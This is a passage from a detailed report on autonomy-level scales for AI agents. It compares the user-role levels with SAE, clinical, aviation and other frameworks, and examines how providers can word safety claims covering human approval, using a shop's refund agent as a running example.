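The user helps shape the plan at user-role Level 3 but only clears blockers at Level 4. An integrator can tell the two levels apart by checking whether the agent waits for comments after it displays a plan, and whether its questions invite free text or just a yes or no. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with the choice of a report's format. A Level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a Level 4 agent chooses a format and asks for confirmation. If the user says no, however, the Level 4 agent offers other formats, which is a little like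 a consultation. A comment box beside the "reject" button would make the levels even harder to tell apart.

The integrator must also judge which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues require approval for such actions at user-role Level 4 but don't define them. The user can list these actions beforehand; otherwise the agent has to recognise them, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult.

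A long list of actions that need approval makes user-role Level 4 resemble user-role Level 1, where the agent also needs an invocation or an approval before it acts. If every action needs approval, the main remaining difference is that the agent makes the plan. With an empty list, the user hears from the agent only about failures and missing passwords, which is close to user-role Level 5. Two shops could both describe their agents as user-role Level 4 even if one requires approval for refunds above $10, so that an employee reviews nearly every refund, and the other only for those above $10,000, so that an employee reviews almost none.

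Safin and Balta distinguish two kinds of pause, both of which can occur at user-role Level 4. A checkpoint stops the workflow at a fixed step, however confident the agent is. In an escalation, the agent itself decides to pause, for example because its inputs contradict each other. An integrator can find a checkpoint in the code and confirm that it works. The integrator can also count escalations in the logs, but someone has to review the finished work to find cases where the agent should have escalated and didn't. The shop's rule for flagging refunds is closer to a checkpoint, because ordinary software can apply it without relying on the model's judgment.

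Feng and colleagues let the approver choose the conditions for approval, but in a company, setting the conditions and giving approval are often separate jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes levels of autonomy for software security, assigns the first to a supervisor and the second to an operator. The refund employee may be only an operator in this sense. If a manager raises the threshold from $100 to $1,000, the employee remains the approver but no longer makes most of the decisions.

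Moving from user-role Level 4 to Level 5 removes every control except the off switch. At Level 5, the integrator should find no approval points, message channels or pause buttons in the settings or interface. Some agents fall between the two levels. If the shop's staff could send corrections while the agent reads orders but never had to approve anything, the agent would lack the approvals of Level 4 but allow involvement that Level 5 excludes.

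Adopters of the scale have changed its top level. Safin and Balta let a person intervene at Level 5, as in their example of a supervisor who reviews flagged exceptions. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, the Level 5 user can only monitor, and the description omits the off switch. Assessors using different versions of the scale could therefore all place an agent at Level 5 but disagree about whether anyone can stop it.

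Feng and colleagues list an off switch as a required control only at user-role Level 5, and they don't say that requirements carry over between levels. An agent that asks for approval of risky actions but has no off switch would therefore meet the listed requirements for user-role Level 4. A provider whose safety argument depends on an off switch has to ask for one separately, much as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records stop mechanisms separately from the level.

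### Whether the user has to be a person

Feng and colleagues define the user as the entity, "human or AI", that issues the initial request for an agent's services. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent doesn't become the chatbot's user if it asks a follow-up question, because it didn't start the exchange.

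This definition lets the scale cover multi-agent systems, but a level alone no longer shows whether a person is involved. Suppose the chatbot runs at user-role Level 5 and approves the consequential actions of the medical agent, which runs at user-role Level 4. A provider could correctly say that the medical agent never exceeds Level 4, even though no person approves anything.

The refund agent is harder to classify at night, when a second AI model approves the flagged refunds. An AI can be a user, but the second model didn't issue the initial request. If asking a question doesn't make the medical agent a user, approving a refund shouldn't make the second model one either. On this reading, the agent pays refunds at night without any approval from its user, so it doesn't stay at user-role Level 4.

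The definition is hard to apply even to the daytime refunds, which a customer requests and an employee approves. If the customer is the user, the agent acts without the user's involvement once the request has arrived. If the shop is the user because it put the agent to work, the employee acts on the shop's behalf and the daytime refunds are at user-role Level 4. The second reading seems closer to what Feng and colleagues intended, but they don't discuss a case in which the person who asks, the person who approves and the owner are all different. The shop's customer most resembles a passenger in the SAE vocabulary, which is better suited to such cases because it has separate terms for the passenger, the driver, the fallback-ready user, the remote assistant and the dispatcher who sends out a driverless car.

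Other groups usually assume that the user is a person. The TrustX framework uses the scale to describe an agent's autonomy "in relation to its human user". Safin and Balta write "human" where Feng and colleagues write "user", and they say autonomy increases when a specialised agent takes over a subtask from a person. If approval counts as such a subtask, the refund agent becomes more autonomous each evening, when an agent takes over approval from the employee.

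Some newer schemes explicitly allow a substitute for human approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a level at which an agent may take a consequential action only after "human approval or equivalent external confirmation". An assessor would have to decide whether approval from the shop's second model is equivalent to approval from its employee. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) lists a similar arrangement, "agent-approving agents", among the practices at the frontier of software engineering.

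An AI approver may be useful because it can examine every request at any hour. But it may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both run on the same model, and it can't be held responsible for a bad payment. Tests with human approvers don't show how well an AI approver would catch errors. If a provider's safety claim depends on a human approver, the provider has to state that in the claim, because "user-role Level 4" doesn't require one.

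### Comparison with the SAE levels

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) reserves the word "user" for humans. A revision replaced that edition in September 2026. It has new short descriptions of the levels, but it still defines them by who performs the driving and the fallback, and the user is still human.

| Part of the scale | SAE levels (2021 definitions) | User-role levels |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a level | One feature of a driving system | An agent |
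| Task | Driving, divided into six parts | Whatever the user requests |
| Long-term planning | Outside the scale | One of the main differences between levels |
| Who can be the user | A person | A person or an AI |
| Duty to monitor | The driver's at SAE Levels 0 to 2; the system's at SAE Levels 3 to 5 | None stated for the user, who can watch but need not |
| Taking control | Immediate on request at SAE Levels 1 to 3; may be delayed or unavailable at SAE Levels 4 and 5 | Required at user-role Level 2; may be missing at user-role Level 3 |
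| Fallback after a failure | Assigned to a person or the system at every level | No counterpart |
| Safe final state | Minimal risk condition | No counterpart; user-role Level 5 has an off switch |
| Operating conditions | Limited at SAE Levels 1 to 4; unlimited at SAE Level 5 | Outside the level |
| Who chooses the level | The manufacturer | The agent's developer |
| Meaning of the numbers | Names without a ranking | Increasing autonomy |

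The most important difference for a safety claim is that user-role Levels 4 and 5 have no required fallback. At Level 4 the agent refers failures to the user, and at Level 5 it keeps trying solutions or finds a way around the problem. Neither description requires the agent to reach a safe state if the user doesn't answer or no solution works.

In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 car stops because it detects an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. A user-role Level 4 agent may also wait for a person's approval, but unlike the car, it may not have stopped at a safe point first. For example, the refund agent might ask for approval after it has marked an order as refunded but before it has paid the customer. The records would then be wrong until the employee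 replies.

Feng and colleagues list an open question about what should happen after someone uses the off switch. SAE International has considered similar cases in cars. Passengers in a car without driving controls may have an emergency stop lever, which makes the car either reach a minimal risk condition or stop in its path. An SAE Level 4 car that a person can also drive may delay handing over control if doing so immediately would be dangerous, such as in a fast convoy with small gaps between vehicles. Similarly, if the shop switches off the refund agent halfway through a batch and the log is incomplete, the agent may pay some customers twice when it restarts. No user-role Level guarantees a safe way to stop, so the shop has to design and test one.

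The user-role levels also don't include an operational design domain. Feng and colleagues hold the model, tools and environment constant in their example, and propose recording them beside the maximum level in an "autonomy certificate". This resembles how SAE International pairs a level with a domain. But SAE Level 3 and 4 features must also monitor the limits of their domain and prevent operation outside them, which the user-role levels don't require. If the shop starts selling in a country with different refund laws, its agent can go on issuing refunds under the old rules. Its user-role level will not change if the same employee still approves the same kinds of request.

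## Other scales of agent autonomy and how they disagree

There are many alternatives to the user-role levels, and most grade something other than the user's role. *Defining AI Agents* sorts recent scales by whether they grade the tasks an agent performs, the agent's role, or the user's role. Several newer proposals grade the permission an agent needs before it acts. A provider and an integrator who use different scales therefore can't directly compare level numbers.

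### Older scales of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea robots. At level 1 a person decides and does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object and then acts. From level 7 up it acts by itself and reports less to people at each level.

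Levels 5 and 6 can look the same on a screen, with a proposed refund and two buttons. But if the employee is at lunch and presses neither button, the system sends the refund at level 6, while the customer has to wait at level 5.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a full description of an agent takes four numbers. The refund agent, for example, might gather the records, analyse the complaint and choose the amount without help, but wait for an employee before it pays.

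### The AI's role and its share of the tasks

*Position* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), includes six levels of autonomy. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool for mundane subtasks, at level 2 a consultant that has a substantive role but only when a person invokes it, and at level 3 an equal collaborator. At level 4, the expert level, the AI drives the interaction while a person gives guidance or does subtasks. The paper uses the name "agent" only for the fully autonomous AI at level 5, so most of the products that companies now sell as agents would fall below that level.

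Morris and colleagues link these levels to a separate scale of capability. A more capable model "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but designers may still choose a lower one. For example, they expect a general AI only slightly better than an unskilled person to work in the consultant role, while a narrow system would need to match the top tenth of skilled adults.

Each level has a one-line definition, and the examples don't always clarify the boundaries between levels. Protein folding illustrates level 4, but a scientist who submits a protein and waits for its predicted structure has invoked the AI, which sounds like level 2.

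*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels to grade how much of the work an agent can do without oversight. The person or system that directs the agent is its "principal".

- A.0: the agent acts only as the principal dictates.
- A.1: it can do a single task automatically.
- A.2: it can do a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take control.
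- A.3: it can do most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions.
- A.4: it can do all tasks in certain circumstances.
- A.5: it can do all tasks without oversight.

SAE International could divide driving into six fixed parts, but office work has no such list, so the share of tasks an agent does independently depends on how the assessor counts them. Suppose that in one month the refund agent reads 10,000 order records and handles 1,000 refunds, 600 of which an employee has to approve. If only refunds count as tasks, the agent does 40% of its tasks independently, which is too few for A.3. If each reading also counts, it does about 95% independently.

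A.4 also differs from SAE Level 4. Both apply only in certain circumstances, but when those circumstances end, an SAE Level 4 car must reach a safe stop by itself, whereas at A.4 the principal provides the oversight. An integrator who assumed the two were equivalent might expect a fallback that the agent doesn't have.

Levels A.0 to A.5 describe what a system "can" do, which mixes ability with permission. A very able agent that the shop allows only to draft emails could rate high for its ability or low for its job. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by using separate scales for capability and permitted autonomy. On the capability scale, levels C3, C4 and C5 correspond to a junior operator, an operator and a plant manager.

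Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's autonomy, its efficacy (its power to affect its environment), the complexity of its goals and its generality, and combine the four grades into a profile. Efficacy depends partly on whether the environment is simulated, mediated by people or physical. The refund agent doesn't fit any of these three categories well, because its payments have real effects, no person carries them out, and the agent handles no physical objects.

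Other scales grade features less closely tied to the human's role. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) gives an agent a higher level as the user gives less input and the developers write less of the code. These two criteria can disagree. For example, a script that pays approved invoices every midnight needs no user input, but its developers wrote all of its code. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) grades agents by how well they form hypotheses, run experiments and reason, because general scales don't cover scientific discovery.

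### What a person has to authorise

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed a five-level scale for AI in medicine:

- A0: informational support
- A1: advisory decision support
- A2: execution after human confirmation
- A3: delegated action within bounds
- A4: adaptive autonomous management

They assign a level to each task-action pair within its workflow, so one product can have several levels. The level depends mainly on whether the system has authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. The assessor records other properties alongside the level, including how strongly the system influences decisions and how far ahead its actions reach.

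At A2, unlike A1, the system prepares actions that are ready to run, such as a completed order for a blood test. A clinician must give explicit, informed authorisation in each case before the system releases the action. At A3, the system no longer needs authorisation for each case. A hospital that approves a general policy for ordering blood tests and then lets the system order them is at A3, even if someone reviews the orders every Friday.

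This border requires the authorisation to come from a person, a point the user-role scale leaves open, so a second AI model's approval at night can't keep the shop's refunds at A2. It is harder to tell from a log of approvals whether the person was "informed". Liu and Liu also leave it to independent studies to test whether different assessors would assign the same levels.

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) distinguished approvals by their scope. Jim Reavis, who heads an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, offered the six levels as a draft for discussion. At Level 0 the AI only informs people. At Level 1 a person approves each action. At Level 2 the person approves a plan or batch of actions, which the AI then carries out. At Level 3 the AI acts within boundaries, such as approving expenses up to $1,000 and referring larger ones to a person. At Level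 4 people only monitor and intervene, and at Level 5 the AI can set its own goals.

Reavis's levels separate arrangements that the user-role scale groups together at Level 4. A shop where an employee approves every refund is at his Level 1, while one where an employee sees only the large refunds is at his Level 3. But his Level 3 doesn't distinguish a $10 limit from a $10,000 one. Reavis accepts that the risk at this level depends heavily on how people set the boundaries and whether software enforces them. He argues that a policy against touching live systems means little if the AI has access to them and nothing stops it.

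*Defining AI Agents* also describes a four-step scale from the OECD. At the first step, the system only recommends actions. At the second, it acts only if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts without human involvement. Like Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 and 6, the two middle steps differ in what happens when the person says nothing.

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) divides authority into four kinds: to execute a task, to break it into subtasks, to start new tasks, and to change who works with whom. Each kind can be granted or withheld, which gives 16 combinations, but the paper's five levels, AL0 to AL4, use only four of them. AL2 allows only execution, and AL3 adds breaking down tasks and starting new ones, so no level fits an agent that may divide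 a refund case into steps but may not open a new case.

### The same words and numbers at different levels

The user-role scale by Feng and colleagues puts "consultant" and "collaborator" in the opposite order from the scale by Morris and colleagues, because it names the user's role rather than the AI's. The biomedical scale and the user-role scale both put "collaborator" at level 2, but the term describes the agent in the first and the user in the second.

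Two companies can both use "consultant" correctly and mean different levels of autonomy. Suppose a provider has tested an agent that acts only when someone invokes it, and writes that its safety claims hold "up to consultant level", meaning the level as Morris and colleagues define it. The shop reads the phrase on the user-role scale and deploys an agent that plans the work and does most of it, occasionally asking staff for their opinion.

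Using numbers instead of names doesn't help much, as the meanings of "3" show.

| Scale | Meaning of 3 | Must a person approve individual actions? |
|---|---|---|
| User-role | The agent plans and does most tasks, and consults the user | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI and the person collaborate as equals | Not stated |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The agent does most tasks independently | The principal, who may be an AI, gives input on critical decisions |
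| Liu and Liu | The system acts within bounds | No |
| Reavis | The AI decides within boundaries | Only outside the boundaries |
| Hasan and colleagues | The AI executes, divides and starts tasks within its assigned work | For critical decisions |

Hasan and colleagues matched their levels to Sheridan and Verplank's ten, but only as a point of reference. AL2 corresponds to levels 5 and 6, and AL3 to levels 6 and 7, so an agent that gives people time to object before it acts, at level 6, could be at either AL2 or AL3. To choose between them, the assessor has to know whether the agent may start its own tasks, which the older scale doesn't record.

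### The refund agent on three scales

The table below places the shop's four activities on three scales. It treats the shop, represented by its employees, as the user of the agent.

| Activity | User-role Level | Morris and colleagues | Liu and Liu | Is a translation safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading orders | 5, if staff can only watch or switch it off | Unclear: a mundane subtask, as at 1, but nobody invokes it | A0 | No. The activity is at the top of one scale and the bottom of another |
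| Drafting emails | 2 | 2 if staff request each draft; otherwise closer to 3 | A2 if staff can send the draft as it stands; A1 if they must copy it elsewhere | No. The level depends on who starts the draft and who sends it |
| Refunds by day | 4 | 4 | A2 for flagged refunds; A3 for the rest | No. One level on the first two scales covers two levels on the third |
| Refunds at night | Above 4, but disputed | 5 | A3 | No. The scales treat the second AI model differently |

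The scales differ most on reading orders. This activity has the highest level on the user-role scale because nobody takes part in it, but the lowest on the clinical scale because the agent only gathers information. A provider that prohibited user-role Level 5 to keep customers safe would prohibit the agent's least dangerous function and still allow it to pay refunds during the day.

In the email example, small details of the interface can change the agent's level. If the draft appears in a window with a "send" button, the agent has prepared an action that is ready to run, but if staff have to paste the text into another program, it has only given advice. In both cases the text is the same and staff have the same opportunity to correct it.

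The clinical scale requires the shop to split daytime refunds into two activities, because an employee checks each flagged refund but nobody checks the others before the agent pays them. This takes more work but gives a more useful answer.

The levels don't translate from one scale to another, but several scales separate actions that need a person's case-by-case approval from actions that don't. The line falls between levels 5 and 6 of the 1978 scale, between the OECD's second and third steps, and between A2 and A3 in medicine. The user-role scale has no such line, since an agent at its Level 4 may need approval for one payment and not for the next. A provider and a shop that use different scales could still agree on which actions need case-by-case approval.

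### The dispute over single ladders

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The board, a committee of outside advisers, had reviewed many studies of levels that the department had paid for, and concluded that they did little to help people design autonomous systems.

One of its reasons was that a system can be at several levels at once. A drone may steer itself along a route while a person decides where to point its camera. The refund agent can likewise read an order on its own but must wait for an employee to approve a payment. The division of work also changes during a mission, so a single level for the whole mission is misleading.

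The board also complained that levels draw attention to the machine and away from how people and machines work together. It found that developers had treated the levels as a roadmap and added automatic functions without making the whole system more resilient. It linked some of the new ways highly automated systems failed to deaths from friendly fire.

Instead of levels, the board proposed that designers ask how the work is divided among people of different rank, how that division changes from one phase of a mission to the next, and what the design gives up in return for its benefits. For the refund agent, designers would examine the manager who sets the limits as well as the employee who approves payments, and an outage of the payment service as well as normal operation. They would also consider that a design paying most customers within seconds may be hard to correct when the refund policy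 changes.

The board was advising people who design and buy military equipment, and its advice doesn't rule out using a level to state which deployments a provider has tested. Its objection that a system can operate at several levels at once does apply to a provider that gives its whole product one number. Its complaint that levels ignore people applies less to the user-role scale, which grades the user's role.

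Researchers who study human operators have also questioned the evidence for levels-of-automation models. David Kaber argued that the field should move away from constrained, artificial experiments and study the problems designers face in real operating environments. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of his criticism. The models may not accurately predict how operators behave in complex systems. If so, a level alone is weak evidence of how well an employee will catch a bad refund.

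Critics also disagree about whether giving an agent more autonomy must reduce human control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that an agent can have more autonomy only if outside direction is less frequent or weaker. Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that a system can have high levels of both automation and human control. A modern camera, for instance, sets its own focus and exposure while the photographer chooses every picture. If Shneiderman is right, a scale that runs from human control to machine control leaves out some of the best designs.

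A ladder is easiest to defend when it is used for one task at a time. This deals with the problem of simultaneous levels, because each task-action pair gets its own number. The shop can still compare different tasks, such as its refunds and its emails, or compare its refunds with another shop's, and a provider can say which tasks its claim covers.

Parasuraman and colleagues propose four numbers per task, which describe the task better than a single number but are harder to rank. Suppose one agent is at level 8 for analysis and level 5 for action, and another is at level 5 for analysis and level 8 for action. Neither is higher overall, so a claim that covers agents "up to level N" has no meaning unless the provider sets a separate limit for each function. With limits of 8 for analysis and 5 for action, the claim would cover the first agent and exclude the second.

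Liu and Liu's method is a reasonable compromise because it bases the level on authority to act and has the assessor record the other properties separately. It works only if the shop reads those records too, because a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund can both be at A3.

### Fields where a level decides the evidence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the clearest example of a regulator that links AI levels to evidence. It divides AI systems into three levels, each with two parts.

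| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information |
| 1B | Helps a person make decisions |
| 2A | Makes decisions and acts under a person's direction |
| 2B | Makes decisions and acts under a person's supervision, with authority shared between them |
| 3A | Makes decisions and acts, but a person can override it |
| 3B | Makes decisions and acts, and a person can't override it |

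The first three steps follow the functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separated: information, analysis, decision and action. The later ones depend on who has authority. At 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the person and the AI follow a division of work that the designers set in advance. At 2B, which it calls collaboration, they share an understanding of the situation and can redistribute the work as the situation changes. An inspector can find a fixed division of work in the design documents, but would need to judge whether a pilot and an AI share an understanding. EASA's scale puts collaboration above cooperation and close to the top of what the agency's guidance covers.

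The level and the harm that a failure could cause both help determine which safety objectives the applicant must meet, so a Level 1 system in a critical role may need more rigorous evidence than a Level 2 system in a minor one. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, which makes it one of the nearest equivalents to "up to level N". But that restriction defines which systems the guidance applies to, and the applicant still has to show that its system is safe. EASA has since begun turning the guidance into formal rules.

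*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes a similar link for large research facilities, where visiting scientists have 48 to 96 hours with an instrument such as a powerful X-ray source. Its six-level scale, modelled on SAE's, would require a safety case before an AI system runs experiments at Level 4.

Level 3 on this scale is unusual because it has a numerical test. The system has to read the detector, interpret the data and move the equipment within a tenth of the time in which the sample changes. If a crack grows by one micrometre per second and the scientist wants to see details of 0.1 micrometres, the sample changes every 100 milliseconds, so the whole cycle must take no more than 10 milliseconds. Sending a 100-megabyte image over a standard fast network takes about 80 milliseconds, so the system falls back to passive monitoring, at Level 1.

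Two assessors with a stopwatch should agree on this result, an advantage few other autonomy scales have. But the test measures speed, and a faster system doesn't necessarily need less supervision. A better network could raise an AI system's level without any change to its software or to anyone's authority.

Reavis proposes using his levels to decide who must approve a deployment. A business owner could authorise Level 1, while Level 3 might need a review board and Level 4 might need a senior executive to accept the risk in writing. Reviews could be yearly at Level 1 and weekly at Level 4. Reavis also asks how an auditor would verify that a system operates at its stated level.

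In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, the user-role level helps decide which controls a company should use. Levels 1 and 2 point to low risk, 3 and 4 to medium, and 5 to high. The framework also scores twelve other properties, and a single high score, such as for full authority to carry out transactions, puts the agent in the top tier. The shop's refunds would probably be in the top tier both day and night, so the user-role level would not change their tier.

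### Official standards for agents

No scale for AI agents is as established as J3016 is for cars. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, has included levels of automation since 2022. The levels are no automation, assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation, full automation and autonomy. At the autonomy level, a system can change its own goals or its intended domain of use. The standard briefly describes each level for AI systems in general, but doesn't specify when an agent needs approval or which tools it may use.

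The main AI management standards don't include a scale of agent autonomy. The TrustX framework bases much of its risk scoring on ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, and on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. But it takes its autonomy scale from Feng and colleagues, and argues that general-purpose risk frameworks weren't designed for agents. It also notes that the Federal Reserve's guidance on risks from banks' models excludes generative and agentic AI.

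NIST has earlier experience with autonomy levels. In the 2000s it led work on a framework for unmanned vehicles that used three measures: the difficulty of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the vehicle's independence from people. The Defense Science Board's critics of single scales would later have preferred this kind of approach.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is closer to the shop's needs. It distinguishes degrees of human involvement, from a person who directs the agent's steps to one who only observes. But it is voluntary and doesn't specify what evidence a provider must supply at each degree. Researchers were still proposing new scales in late 2026. Hasan and colleagues published one in September, and Liu and Liu published another on 24 November.

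## Writing a safety claim that holds up to a given level

There is no official autonomy scale for agents, so a provider that wants to limit its safety claims by autonomy level has to define the limit itself. Feng and colleagues propose doing this with an autonomy certificate, a document that sets the highest user-role Level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) and its environment.

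### The autonomy certificate

The certificate would come from an outside body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, the non-profit evaluator METR or a private company. The provider would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is built like a safety case but concludes that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a new version of the agent or the case.

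A user-role Level 4 certificate for the refund agent would show that it asks for approval of consequential actions, but not that its refunds are correct. Feng and colleagues suggest including the autonomy case in a safety case. For example, evidence that a Level 3 agent consults its user before acting could support an argument that it is safe in a high-stakes setting. In contract terms, the certificate helps to show that the assumption about autonomy holds, but the provider still has to show that the guarantee follows from that assumption.

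A change to the technical specification or the environment can invalidate the certificate. For instance, a new tool that can alter a database creates more situations in which the agent may need approval. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard creates new tasks for the agent and the user to divide. The developer then has to reapply with an updated agent and autonomy case, though the outside body may review minor updates faster.

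This rule causes problems for integrators, who almost always change something. The shop connects the agent to its own order records, writes its own prompts and decides who approves refunds. If each change voids the certificate, few customers will have a valid one. The provider could ask for a certificate that covers a range of set-ups, such as any order database that meets a given description, but the tests would have to cover the same range.

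### How providers describe human review

Providers already ask for human review, usually for particular actions or uses and without mentioning a level.

Google's *Computer use* is a guide for developers whose agents operate a screen through its Gemini models. The model suggests an action, such as a click, and an internal safety system may classify it as allowed, blocked or "require_confirmation", which means the user has to approve it. According to a May 2026 version of the guide, an action also counts as allowed if the response contains no safety decision. A developer who finds no decision in a log therefore can't tell from that alone whether the safety system examined the action.

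The model only suggests actions, and the integrator's application carries them out, so the integrator has to build the mechanism for stopping an action. Google lets developers switch off some of its safety policies. In June 2026 it added a note that confirmation requests may still appear after developers do this, and that applications must still handle them, according to the change log in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026). If the user refuses an action, the application might send the model different feedback or end the session, according to Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*.

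Anthropic's *Usage Policy* instead sets requirements for high-risk uses. In the May 2026 version, these apply to "specific consumer-facing use cases that pose an elevated risk of harm", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026). Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of August 2025 explained that legal, financial and employment-related uses need a human in the loop and disclosure that AI is involved. It also clarified that the requirements don't apply to dealings between businesses.

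In an archived version of the policy, whose wording may no longer apply, Anthropic specifies who must review what, and when. A "qualified professional in that field" must review any content for consumers "prior to dissemination". This requirement fits the shop's emails better than its refunds, because a payment is not obviously "content". It is also unclear whether refunding a pair of shoes counts as a financial use.

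OpenAI's approach, in which developers mark a tool as needing approval, is the easiest of the three to apply to refunds because the shop can mark the payment tool and check the setting. But all three are instructions or conditions of use. Following them does not give an integrator a guarantee that it can use as a premise in its own safety case.

### What "up to" assumes

Suppose the provider has tested the refund agent at user-role Level 4 and claims that it never refunds more than the customer paid (a spending cap) and that at most 5 refunds in 1,000 break the shop's refund policy (an error limit). If the provider writes that both hold "up to Level 4", it also promises them for Level 2, where staff can edit the agent's work and take over.

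The spending cap still holds at Level 2 if the payment tool enforces it. The tool rejects any payment larger than the order amount, whether the agent or an employee entered it. The cap fails only if an employee who takes over can pay through another screen that lacks this check.

The error limit may not carry over to Level 2. In the provider's tests (the numbers are invented), the agent proposed 1,000 refunds, 20 of which broke the policy. Staff could only approve or reject, and they rejected 15 of the 20, so 5 bad refunds went out. At Level 2, staff can also change the amounts. If the agent makes the same proposals and staff catch the same 15 but mistype the amount on 10 good refunds, 15 bad refunds go out, three times the limit.

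A takeover can cause a bad refund even when nobody mistypes anything. Suppose the agent has sent a payment but hasn't yet marked the order as refunded. An employee takes over, sees the refund listed as unpaid and pays it by hand, so the customer receives the money twice. The provider could not have found this fault in tests where staff only approved or rejected refunds.

A claim that an agent won't take certain bad actions generally also holds at a lower autonomy level if the extra human involvement can only prevent actions. A person who edits, instructs or takes over creates new sequences of events, for which the provider has no test results. Even a refusal can do this if the agent responds by trying something else. A claim that the agent will do something, such as pay every valid refund within two days, can fail simply because the agent has to wait for approval.

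The plans for certification add to the problem. Feng and colleagues expect evaluators to concentrate on when and how the agent asks for feedback at user-role Levels 2 and 3, and on long-term planning at Levels 4 and 5. A provider that followed this plan for a Level 4 certificate might barely test when and how the agent asks for feedback, which matters most at Level 2.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher autonomy level. On their scale, an agent at L0 only suggests actions, at L1 proposes plans, at L2 acts within boundaries, and at L3 works fully autonomously within them. They adopt the stricter testing as a design rule and call it an axiom, "not a theorem".

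The rule is a sensible way to allocate testing, but it doesn't show that an agent that passes at L3 would pass at L1. It requires the L3 test set to be larger, but not to contain the L1 tests. Even if it did, the overall pass rate could hide poor results on the L1 tests. In their system, an agent needs to pass 95% of scenarios for approval and is rejected below 80%. Suppose an agent passes 95 of 100 scenarios, and all five failures are among the 20 in which a person changes its plan. The agent is approved, even though its 75% pass rate on those 20 scenarios is below the rejection threshold.

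The upper limit can also be misleading. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent at user-role Level 4 that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one at Level 5. A provider that excludes Level 5 to prevent unsupervised payments therefore has to define what counts as approval.

Draft legislation in Utah on AI in medicine requires a licensed clinician to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). On that model, an employee of the shop would check each flagged refund against its order. A manager who accepts fifty refunds at once would not meet that definition. Testing would still be needed to find out whether the employee catches the mistakes.

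A provider that has tested only at Level 4 can avoid most of these problems by writing "at user-role Level 4" and adding other levels after testing them.

### The operational envelope

Several proposals from 2026 keep an autonomy level but surround it with other conditions. Tuan and Sanyal define an agent's "operational envelope" as five items, ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩. For the refund agent they might be:

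- Π, the permitted actions, such as reading an order and paying a refund
- Σ, the subject areas in which the agent may work, such as returned goods
- Φ, the safety properties that must always hold, such as never showing a customer someone else's data
- Γ, the rules that govern its decisions, such as consumer law
- Λ, the autonomy level, from L0 to L3

A run of the agent is a series of situations s and actions a. The run complies with the envelope if, at every step i:

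aᵢ ∈ Π, and domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ, and φ(sᵢ) holds for every φ in Φ, and γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) holds for every γ in Γ.

A run is compliant only if, at every step, the agent takes a permitted action, stays within its subject areas, keeps every safety property and obeys every rule.

The autonomy level, Λ, is part of the envelope but doesn't appear in this condition. Even if the envelope sets the level at L0, where a person must approve every action, a run in which the agent pays an $80 refund without an employee's approval can comply. The provider can fix this by adding a rule to Γ that forbids paying a flagged refund without prior approval. A program can then check each payment against that rule without using the level.

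Tuan and Sanyal would record the envelope in a signed "trust certificate", together with the test scenarios, the results and a verdict. The signature ties the certificate to specific versions of the agent's code, the model and the ontology (a structured description of the industry's concepts and rules), and a change to any of them voids the certificate. This makes many changes easy to detect, but the signature would still match if the shop replaced its human approver with a second AI model outside the signed code.

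The method is also at an early stage. Tuan and Sanyal want the test scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations. In their pilot, which used checklists of 125 legal requirements from four industries, scenarios generated from the ontology covered 48.3% on average. That was better than the 33.1% from a method based on imaginary users, but the improvement over prompting a model with the agent's role and industry was not statistically significant.

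### A chain of contracts with probabilities

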